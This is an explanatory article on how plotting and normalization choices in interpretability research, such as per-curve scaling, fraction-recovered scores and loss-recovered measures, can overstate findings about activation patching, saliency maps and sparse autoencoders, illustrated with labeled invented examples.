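# How plotting and normalization choices can overstate interpretability findings

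## What happens between a measurement inside a model and the published figure?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, including which internal quantities carry which information and which of them produce a given behaviour. Its mechanistic branch tries to explain behaviour through the network's own components. It deals mostly with language models and presents much of its evidence in figures, such as a curve over the model's layers, a heatmap over layers and word positions, or a bar showing a score. Researchers make a series of decisions when they turn the many numbers they get from a model into a figure, and some of those decisions can make an effect look bigger, more sharply located or more specific than the numbers warrant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its list of six principles, numbered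 from zero, with the principle that whatever a researcher infers about a mechanism depends on how they measured it.

### From text to a score for every token

A language model handles text in pieces, or tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of them, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Most of the models that researchers study this way are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through their parts in order. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, whose several "heads" move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block (usually "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms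 the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update on. The running total is the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for this way of looking at a transformer. After the last layer, $L$, the total is

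$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with.

The model then multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the vector is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term from every head and every MLP (setting aside a rescaling step). It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

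The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Rome", 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "London", the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 1 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one, here 5 − 3 = 2. They may also report a token's rank, which is its place when all tokens are ordered by score. If the logit for "Paris" rose to 4.9, the apparent size of the effect would depend on the measure. The logit difference would fall from 2 to 0.1 and the probability of "Rome" from 87% to 52%, but "Rome" would still rank first.

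### What the common methods measure

An activation is an intermediate value that a model computes on the way to its output. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model gets the original prompt and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the model gets an altered prompt. In the patched run, the model gets the altered prompt again, but the researcher restores one component's activation from the clean run. The patching effect is the difference between the patched and corrupted outputs. Researchers also patch corrupted activations into the clean run to see which replacements break the behaviour.

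The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It involves no intervention and gives a score for every token at every depth. A researcher can then plot, for example, the layer at which the eventual answer enters the top twenty. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that intermediate layers may not store information in the format that the output step requires. They add that a token found this way is at most information recoverable from the activation, which does not establish whether the model uses it. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction and cite a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise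 it.

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute the vector by taking the average activation over examples of one behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average over examples of the opposite behaviour. When the model runs, the activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Researchers then measure how the model's behaviour changes as $\alpha$ varies, such as how often it refuses or how far the logit of some answer moves.

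A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. For each token, the SAE produces a short list of features with a strength for each. Researchers name a feature after what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. They also measure how well the model still performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. As Barez and colleagues note, a good reconstruction does not prove that the SAE has captured the model's computation, since it may produce the same vector in a different way.

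A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the model, replacing the other activations with averages or with values from corrupted prompts. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit then reproduces. If the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4 in the full model and 3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness on this measure is 75%. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

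### One patching experiment, from prompt to plot

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) introduces the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Suppose a researcher runs that experiment on a six-layer model. The model and its numbers are invented for this example, but the steps are ordinary.

The researcher needs a second prompt, and the choice determines which components patching can find. "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so patching will pick out components that process the landmark. "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out those that track the language. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" would pick out those that control which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. Patching cannot detect a component that works identically on both prompts, however much the answer depends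 on it.

The researcher then chooses a metric, in this case the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Probability or rank would also work, but could give a differently shaped curve. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The clean run scores +3.0 and the corrupted run −2.0. The researcher then patches the clean MLP output into the corrupted run, one layer at a time.

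A patched score of −0.5 means little to a reader who does not know those two numbers, so the next step is to choose reference points, the values that a normalized score counts as 0 and as 1. The common choice is

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a transformer that predicts a property of elliptic curves, uses this exact formula. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, uses a variant and cautions that scores can fall below 0 or above 1. Its code also takes the absolute value of the denominator, so on prompts the model gets wrong, a higher score does not mean a more wrong answer. The axis label "normalized logit difference" would fit either version.

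| Layer | Logit difference after patching | Change from corrupted run | Fraction recovered | Divided by the curve's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether 0.30 is a large recovery depends on the baseline, a rival method or control that the researcher puts through the same test. This experiment especially needs one because the corrupted model favours "Paris". A patch that merely garbles the computation, until the model has no preference between the two cities, can move the logit difference from −2.0 to 0. That is a normalized recovery of 0.40, more than layer 3 achieved. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive. A sensible control would patch in activations from an unrelated prompt, or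 patch randomly chosen components of the same size.

The example so far uses one pair of prompts, but a published result usually aggregates many (the elliptic-curve experiment averages over 200 pairs). An average of 0.30 could mean that every pair recovers 30%, or that 60 pairs recover completely and 140 don't recover at all. Other summaries leave out different information. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how language models recover from corrupted inputs, reports the mean absolute change in a logit, among other quantities. This measure treats a push towards the answer the same as a push away from it. The paper also sorts token positions by effect, largest first, and plots the running total to show that a few positions account for most of the repair. Any curve built in that order climbs fastest at the start, so the evidence is how steep the climb is.

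The researcher may next drop some of the results, for example by showing only layer 3 in the main text, or only the prompts on which the patch worked well. If the researcher picks the best of many results and reports its score on the same data, that score will tend to be too high, because the result came first partly by luck. This upward bias is called the selection effect. Measuring the chosen result again on fresh data removes the bias. Disclosing the selection in a caption warns the reader but doesn't correct the score.

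The values may also be rescaled. Per-curve normalization divides each curve by its own maximum or range so that all curves reach the same height. In the table's last column, this turns a recovery of 0.30 into a peak of 1.00. Finally, researchers choose how to draw the figure, including where the axis starts, which value gets the darkest colour, whether to show error bars, and what to call the quantity in the caption.

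These decisions are routine. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) listed seven that an analyst must make just to find a circuit, including the metric, the corrupted prompts and the size threshold. Every option it considered came from a published implementation, and the planned combinations of those options numbered 18,480.

### Four claims that a figure can inflate

A figure overstates a finding when a reasonable reader would draw a stronger conclusion from it than the measurements support. The remedy depends on what that conclusion is.

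The most basic claim a figure can overstate is that an effect exists. In the imaginary experiment, the 0.30 at layer 3 might be only damage, and the reader cannot tell without a control. A figure can also overstate the size of an effect. Someone who sees the rescaled curve reach 1.00 may conclude that layer 3 restores the whole answer, when it closes less than a third of the gap. Claims about location can be overstated too. A heatmap with layer 3 in black and the rest in pale grey suggests that the model handles the landmark there, although layer 4 has an effect two thirds as large. Even if the heatmap is accurate, a claim about location can be too strong, because the experiment patched only MLP outputs and could not have found an attention head.

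The last claim is specificity, meaning that a component or direction serves this behaviour in particular. A patching curve for a single behaviour cannot establish this. Barez and colleagues propose a score that divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If the layer 3 patch shifts "Rome" against "Paris" by 1.5, and shifts four unrelated contrasts by 1.5 each, the score is 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.2. The effect on "Rome" against "Paris" would still be real and equally large, and its curve would look the same.

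Some overstated figures are wrong because the code has a bug, the axis is mislabeled, or the caption describes a prompt as typical when it was the best of fifty. These need a correction. Many more plot every point according to the stated procedure and mention the normalization in the caption, but still lead readers to believe too much. These figures are accurate and don't need retracting, but they may need a second panel in raw units or a more narrowly worded caption. Barez and colleagues recommend narrow wording for negative results too. A team that has searched only the components with the top tenth of attribution scores should report that it found no deception circuit among those components, not that none exists. It can be hard to tell which kind of figure one is looking at, for instance when the normalization is mentioned only in an appendix, but the distinction affects how one judges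 the researchers and whether the underlying result survives.

The same choices can also make an effect look too small. Every patched score in the table is negative, so "Paris" stays ahead of "Rome" throughout. A researcher who had counted only whether "Rome" came first would have drawn a flat line at zero and missed the effect in layers 2 to 4. Self-repair inside the model can also make an effect look smaller. When a researcher disables an attention head, later components sometimes make up part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which would mean the experiment shows only about 30% of what the head normally contributes. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input, so no single correction factor would undo it.

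## What does scaling each curve to its own maximum hide?

In the patching example, dividing a curve by its own maximum turned a recovery of 0.30 into a peak of 1.00. With a single curve, a reader who knows the maximum can multiply by it to recover the original values. The problem is worse when a figure compares several curves, each divided by its own maximum, because equal heights no longer mean equal effects and curves of very different sizes can look alike.

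### Four ways to rescale a curve

Let $x_\ell$ be the effect that a researcher measures at layer $\ell$. The three usual formulas are

$$\frac{x_\ell}{\max_k |x_k|}, \qquad \frac{x_\ell - \min_k x_k}{\max_k x_k - \min_k x_k}, \qquad \frac{x_\ell - \bar{x}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the curve's average over layers and $s$ its standard deviation.

Dividing each curve by its maximum preserves signs, zeros, and the ratios between layers, but removes the units and the overall size of the effect.

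The second, min-max scaling, also moves the zero. It always sets the weakest layer to 0, however strong that layer's effect. If a classifier reads a property from four successive layers with accuracies of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, min-max scaling turns them into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The plot keeps the order of the layers and the relative gaps between them, but readers can't tell from it that the first layer was already at 90%.

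The third formula gives z-scores, which are the number of standard deviations each layer's value lies above or below the curve's own average. A z-score of zero means the value is average for that curve, so it doesn't show whether an effect exists. The peak's height can differ between curves, but it depends only on the curve's shape, so multiplying every value by 100 leaves the z-scores unchanged.

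Heatmaps can do the same thing through colour. If each panel has its own colour range, the lightest shade marks that panel's minimum and the darkest its maximum. The panels then look min-max scaled, even though the software never altered the numbers. Readers can still see the raw ranges by comparing the colour bars. Researchers sometimes also clip the range, giving every value above a cutoff the same colour. This stops one extreme cell from washing out the rest, but it hides differences above the cutoff.

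Suppose a researcher measures how much each of four layers adds to the logit of a word for some concept, and does the same for a control word unrelated to the prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | Concept, raw | Control, raw | Concept ÷ max | Control ÷ max | Concept, min-max | Control, min-max | Concept, z | Control, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.05 | −1.07 |
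| 2 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.54 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

The concept's raw peak is 100 times the control's. Adding 6.0 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 400, while adding 0.06 multiplies them by 1.06, which most readers would consider negligible. Dividing each curve by its own maximum makes both peak at 1 and puts the control above the concept in three of the four layers, although the concept's raw values are at least twenty times larger in every layer. With z-scores, the control's peak is slightly higher than the concept's.

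Because each curve was divided by its own maximum, a reader who saw only the scaled curves might conclude that the model handles the concept in layer 3 and the control word in layer 4. If the researcher had divided both curves by the same number, 6.0, the control would never have risen above 0.01, and readers would have had little reason to ask where it peaks.

### Noise has a peak too

The control's values could easily be measurement noise, but its curve still has a peak because some layer always has the largest value. Suppose three curves of pure noise are plotted over 12 layers, and each is equally likely to peak at any layer. The three peaks will fall in different layers about 76% of the time, and a researcher could mistake their order for a finding. Even an order predicted in advance, such as grammar before facts before output, would appear by chance about 13% of the time. Raw curves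 would show that all three peaks are tiny, but per-curve scaling hides this.

Neuroscientists face the same problem on a larger scale. They often record many neurons at once, average each neuron's activity over repeated trials, rescale it, and draw it as one row of a heatmap. Sorting the rows by the time of each neuron's peak produces a diagonal band, as though activity were passing from one neuron to the next. *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* (2018) displays 1,083 neurons from the prefrontal cortex this way, in four experimental conditions. It sorts the neurons by the peak of their average activity across all four conditions, and the sequence looks very similar in each. Some similarity was inevitable because each condition contributed to the average that set the order, so even noise would have left a faint diagonal in all four panels.

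One safeguard is to run the same analysis on data in which no sequence can exist. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* (2016), a study of rats, shifted each neuron's recorded activity by a random amount of time and then sorted the neurons again. The real data had a clearer diagonal than the shifted data at every delay length tested. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* (2024) acknowledges that sorting may be enough to define sequences in shuffled or random data, but reports that the bands of activity it found did not appear after shuffling.

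Another safeguard is to order the curves by their peaks in half the data, such as the odd-numbered trials, and then plot the other half in that order. The diagonal reappears if the sequence is real, but not if it came from sorting noise. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* (2023) used a similar check. For one mouse, it ordered the cells using only the stretch from 1,200 to 1,700 seconds, where the sequences were easiest to see, and found sequences outside that stretch as well.

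The method also works for layer curves. A researcher with 200 prompts can find each curve's peak layer on 100 of them, then plot the curve for the other 100 divided by the peak value from the first half. The plotted value at that layer will be roughly 1 if the peak is real and near 0 on average if it was noise, because the noise in the two halves is independent.

### Saliency maps and the missing signs

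Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about rescaling since 2018, mostly over saliency maps. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. Researchers can test a method for making these maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checking whether the map changes. If it barely changes, it can't be showing much about what the network learned. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that random networks gave maps similar to those of trained ones, both visually and numerically.

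Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, objected on behalf of integrated gradients, a method they had helped to develop. It gives pixel $i$ the score

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the network's score for a class, $x$ the image and $x'$ a baseline image, here all black. The integral adds up how sensitive the class score is to that pixel as the image fades in from black. Because of the factor in front, a pixel that is black in the image gets a score of exactly zero in any network, trained or random.

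This had a large effect on the test because the images were handwritten digits, nearly 80% black. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the scores and then compared maps by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order their pixels. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions. A correlation near 1.0 between the trained and random networks therefore mostly reflected the black background. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, the same as for two maps made by multiplying the image by unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs instead, it fell to zero.

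Sundararajan and Taly also found a scaling problem in the pictures. The scores in an integrated-gradients map add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. As the weights became random, this sum shrank towards zero, but the pictures didn't fade because the software stretched each map's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 255. Sundararajan and Taly kept this stretch in their own figure, but they coloured positive and negative scores separately and printed the raw sum under each map. Their reply covered one method on one dataset, and they claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

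The workshop team's longer study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported results for both signed and unsigned maps. For one photograph of a bird, the integrated-gradients map still showed the bird's outline after the team had randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation of the unsigned maps reflected that similarity, but the correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The team still rescaled every map to between −1 and 1. They acknowledged that this hides the sum of the scores, but argued that it would not change how people perceive the maps.

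I think the two sides were partly answering different questions.

Sundararajan and Taly asked whether the scores depend on what the network learned, and for integrated gradients they do. Adebayo's team also asked whether people could tell a trained network from a random one by looking at the usual picture, and often they could not. The workshop paper's warning still applies to anyone who sees only unsigned, stretched maps, even though much of the problem comes from how the maps were processed.

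The verdict on another method, guided backpropagation, did not depend on scaling in the same way. This method traces the network's sensitivity back to the pixels but discards negative values. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomized. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed this to the choice of task. If an image contains a single centred object, even a random network's map may highlight that object, which is also the right answer. They built tasks in which the right answer covers only part of the image. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both objects in the random one, so it passed the check. Their evidence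 is a weak basis for ranking methods because it consists largely of example maps that they compared by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept dividing a map by its maximum to make it visible, but not to measure how far apart two maps are. The maximum is unstable because it depends on one extreme value and tends to grow with the number of values. The largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. To measure the distance between maps, they divide by the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$, which uses every pixel and leaves zero unchanged. Guided backpropagation still did badly on the randomization test under this scaling, so dividing by the maximum did not cause its poor result.

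They distrusted that result for a different reason. Noisy maps score well on the randomization test because two noisy maps never look alike. When they blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how the network's prediction changed, guided backpropagation did better than several methods that had beaten it on the randomization test. Dividing each curve by a steadier number than its maximum doesn't restore the lost information about size, either. In the four-layer example, dividing by the root mean square gives the concept a peak of 1.77 and the control a peak of 1.70.

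Hedström, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes two of Binder's co-authors, tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). To reduce noise, they averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. This narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also designed a version of the test that keeps the signs and compares each map's complexity before and after full randomization. No method did best on all the datasets and networks.

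These studies used images, and their results may not hold for language models. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran integrated gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - x_i')$. On images, removing the factor cut the similarity between the trained and randomized networks' maps by almost half. On a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the maps changed under randomization with or without the factor. In that model, a word's score is a sum over the numbers in its vector, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

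### How readers judge a stretched axis

A min-max plot has a truncated axis, since it starts at the curve's lowest value. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) tested how such axes affect readers in three online experiments. In the first, 40 people saw bar and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25 or 50%. They rated how different the values were, or how fast they were changing, on a five-point scale. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting at 50% raised it further. Bars and lines gave similar results, although a common rule of thumb allows truncation only for lines.

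In the second experiment, the researchers drew a visible break in the bars or faded them out at the bottom, and neither significantly changed the ratings. In the third, participants first typed in the values of the first and last bars. Truncation didn't make their estimates of the change less accurate, but they still rated the change as larger when the axis was truncated. A reader of an interpretability paper may likewise know from the caption that a curve was rescaled and still come away with too strong an impression, though this is an extrapolation, since the experiments used charts of two or three values and the participants were not specialists.

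Training seems to help only a little. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that truncated graphs also misled PhD students in quantitative fields, though slightly less than humanities students when nobody had warned them about the axes. Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022) reports more hopeful findings by Winnifred Wijnker, in which people misled by a graph did not necessarily stay misled.

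Not every axis should start at zero. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global temperature whose axis starts at 0 °F, which flattens decades of warming into a nearly level line. They argue that no axis is neutral, and that designers have to decide how large a difference matters and choose the range accordingly. For a layer curve, this requires knowing roughly how large an effect would change the model's answer.

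### When scaling is fair, and what should go with it

Scaling is reasonable when the raw units aren't comparable. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how three families of language models answer multiple-choice questions, and noted that models often differ in the scale of their logits. A logit effect of 6 in one model may therefore be no more impressive than an effect of 2 in another. They plotted both logits and probabilities. Probabilities put all the models on the same 0-to-1 scale without dividing each curve by its own maximum. Logits can reveal a component that pushes down an answer whose probability is already close to zero, an effect that may be invisible in probabilities.

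Per-curve scaling is also fair when the claim concerns only the shape of each curve, such as whether an effect peaks at a similar relative depth in a small model and a large one. The raw numbers should still be easy to find. The simplest way to provide them is to put each peak in the legend, as in "concept (peak 6.0 logits)" and "control (peak 0.06 logits)". If the units match, it is better to add a second panel that plots the raw values of both curves on the same axis. A logarithmic axis can keep the smaller curve visible without hiding the hundredfold gap, if all values are positive.

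A plot that compares peaks also needs a noise floor, the height a peak could reach by chance. *Hippocampal sequences represent working memory and implicit timing* (2025) counted a neuron's peak only if it exceeded 95% of the peaks from 2,000 shuffled versions of the data and passed further reliability checks. For a layer curve, a researcher could repeat the measurement with many randomly chosen control words, take the highest value from each curve, and draw a line at the 95th percentile of those values. If the line were at 0.08 in the four-layer example, the control's maximum of 0.06 would not count as a peak, and the figure should not mark a peak layer for the control.

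The right floor depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people. For a language-model counterpart, the paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a version of the model BERT with random weights, and coloured every heatmap cell whose correlation with the reviews' sentiment passed the usual 5% threshold. Several cells passed, although the network had learned nothing. The paper deliberately omitted a correction for the number of cells, which it says would be expected to remove these weak correlations. It describes a harder problem when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomized network. A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so they can carry real information about sentiment. If the claim is that a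 model learned something in training, the figure should therefore include the same curve from a randomized copy of the model, on the same axis and with the same divisor.

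## When a result is a fraction recovered, what is it a fraction of?

A recovered fraction has a fixed scale, unlike a curve divided by its own maximum, because the researcher measures its two reference points separately from the curve. In the Colosseum example, the corrupted run counted as 0 and the clean run as 1, and the score was the share of the gap between them that the patch closed. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though it reads like a percentage of a whole. Moving either reference point also changes the score, even though the effect inside the model stays the same.

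### Scores above 1, below 0 and over tiny gaps

The clean run in that example scored +3.0 and the corrupted run −2.0, a gap of 5.0. A patch that brought the logit difference to +4.0 would score 1.2, because the patched model would favour "Rome" more strongly than the clean model does. A patch that brought it to −3.0 would score −0.2, because it would push the model further towards "Paris" than the corrupted prompt did.

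A score above 100% may mean that a circuit is incomplete rather than especially good. Some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. Suppose three components each add 2 to the logit difference, two others each subtract 1, and nothing else matters. The full model's logit difference is 4. A circuit with only two of the helpful components also reaches 4, or 100%, although it omits three of the five components. Adding the third helpful component raises the score to 150%. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem because it makes the quality of a circuit hard to judge.

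Published faithfulness scores can be far above or below 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small open model, and 0.07 for a circuit in one of Google's Gemma models. The paper says the Pythia circuit's logit difference is over 300% higher than the full model's. A score of 3.48 would make it 248% higher, and only if the logit difference is zero when every component is switched off.

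A tiny denominator can also produce very large scores. If a model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, with logit differences of 0.1 and 0.0, a patch that adds 0.3 scores 3.0. The same 0.3 would score 0.06 in the Colosseum example. Researchers can drop prompt pairs with small gaps, but they should fix the cutoff before seeing the scores and report how many pairs it removed.

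The meaning of 0 also varies between studies. Some divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, so 0 means that the two answers have equal logits. *A Implies B* (2024), which traces how a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model solves small logic puzzles, uses this scale and reports 0.94 for a circuit of 13 attention heads. The empty circuit scores −1.0 because the activations that replace the missing heads come from a prompt with a different answer. Counting the empty circuit as 0 would raise the 13 heads' score only to 0.97.

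The choice matters more for incomplete circuits. When the researchers left out the heads that process the puzzle's facts, the score fell to 0.17, and they describe what remains as almost trivial. Measured from the empty circuit, the same result is 0.585, more than half the distance to the full model. The 0.17 is better for judging whether the circuit still picks the right answer, and the 0.585 is better for judging how much of the difference between the two prompts the circuit carries.

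### Two ways to average a fraction

The score can be averaged over many prompts by taking the mean of the individual fractions or by dividing the total restored by the total gap. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0 on one pair of prompts and by 0.2 on another, and a patch restores 2.0 and 0.3. The fractions are 0.5 and 1.5, and their mean is 1.0, which looks like perfect recovery even though the patch restored only half the gap on one pair and overshot on the other. The second method gives 2.3 / 4.2 = 0.55.

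If $g_i$ is the gap on pair $i$ and $r_i$ the amount restored, the two averages are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{g_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

The second, the ratio of sums, also averages the fractions but weights each one by its gap. In the example, the first pair gets 95% of the weight. This weighting keeps pairs with tiny gaps from inflating the result, but a few pairs with large gaps can dominate it. Gaps with opposite signs also cancel, which can make the denominator tiny again.

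The order of averaging matters for one of the best-known circuits, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang's team averaged the logit differences first and then calculated the percentage recovered. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated the percentage for each prompt before averaging and got substantially higher scores. On several prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

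Even without those outliers, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, which neither average would show. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also match the model on individual prompts, since very high and very low scores may otherwise cancel out in an average. A figure can show the variation by plotting every prompt's score, or at least the median and the spread.

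### Loss recovered

SAE researchers use the same kind of fraction to measure how well a reconstruction preserves a model's predictions. They start from cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. They measure the loss of the intact model, the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the loss under a reference that wipes the activation out:

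$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reference}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{reference}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.45. If zero-ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros, raises the loss to 12, then the SAE recovers 8.55 / 9 = 95% relative to that reference. Mean-ablation, which substitutes the average activation over many texts, might raise the loss only to 6. With that reference, the same SAE recovers 2.55 / 3 = 85%.

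The SAE raises the loss by 0.45 in both cases, which means the model gives the correct token about 36% less probability, on a geometric average. But the fraction the SAE fails to recover is three times as large when measured against the second reference.

The usual reference is the model's loss under zero-ablation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that, with this choice, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) still uses this definition. But a vector of zeros can be far from anything the later layers normally receive, so the model may perform much worse than it would if it only lacked the information in that activation. The higher the reference loss, the closer every SAE gets to 100%. With a reference loss of 12, even an SAE that raised the loss from 3 to 4 would score 89%.

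Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and proposed another measure. Their SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero-ablation, a figure they put in a footnote. In the main text, they instead estimated that training a language model to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

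Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. A figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of GPT-4 has been explained. The same damage looks large when expressed as compute and small when measured against zero-ablation. The compute figure is useful because it describes the damage in terms of something developers pay for. To calculate it, though, researchers need to know how loss falls with compute for comparable models, and outsiders rarely have that information for a commercial model.

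### Does a better reconstruction mean more useful features?

Neither measure shows that an SAE's features are useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, and found that gains on proxy scores such as loss recovered did not reliably carry over to the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries at several levels of detail, were slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs with the same number of active features, but they did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. The paper concluded that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient.

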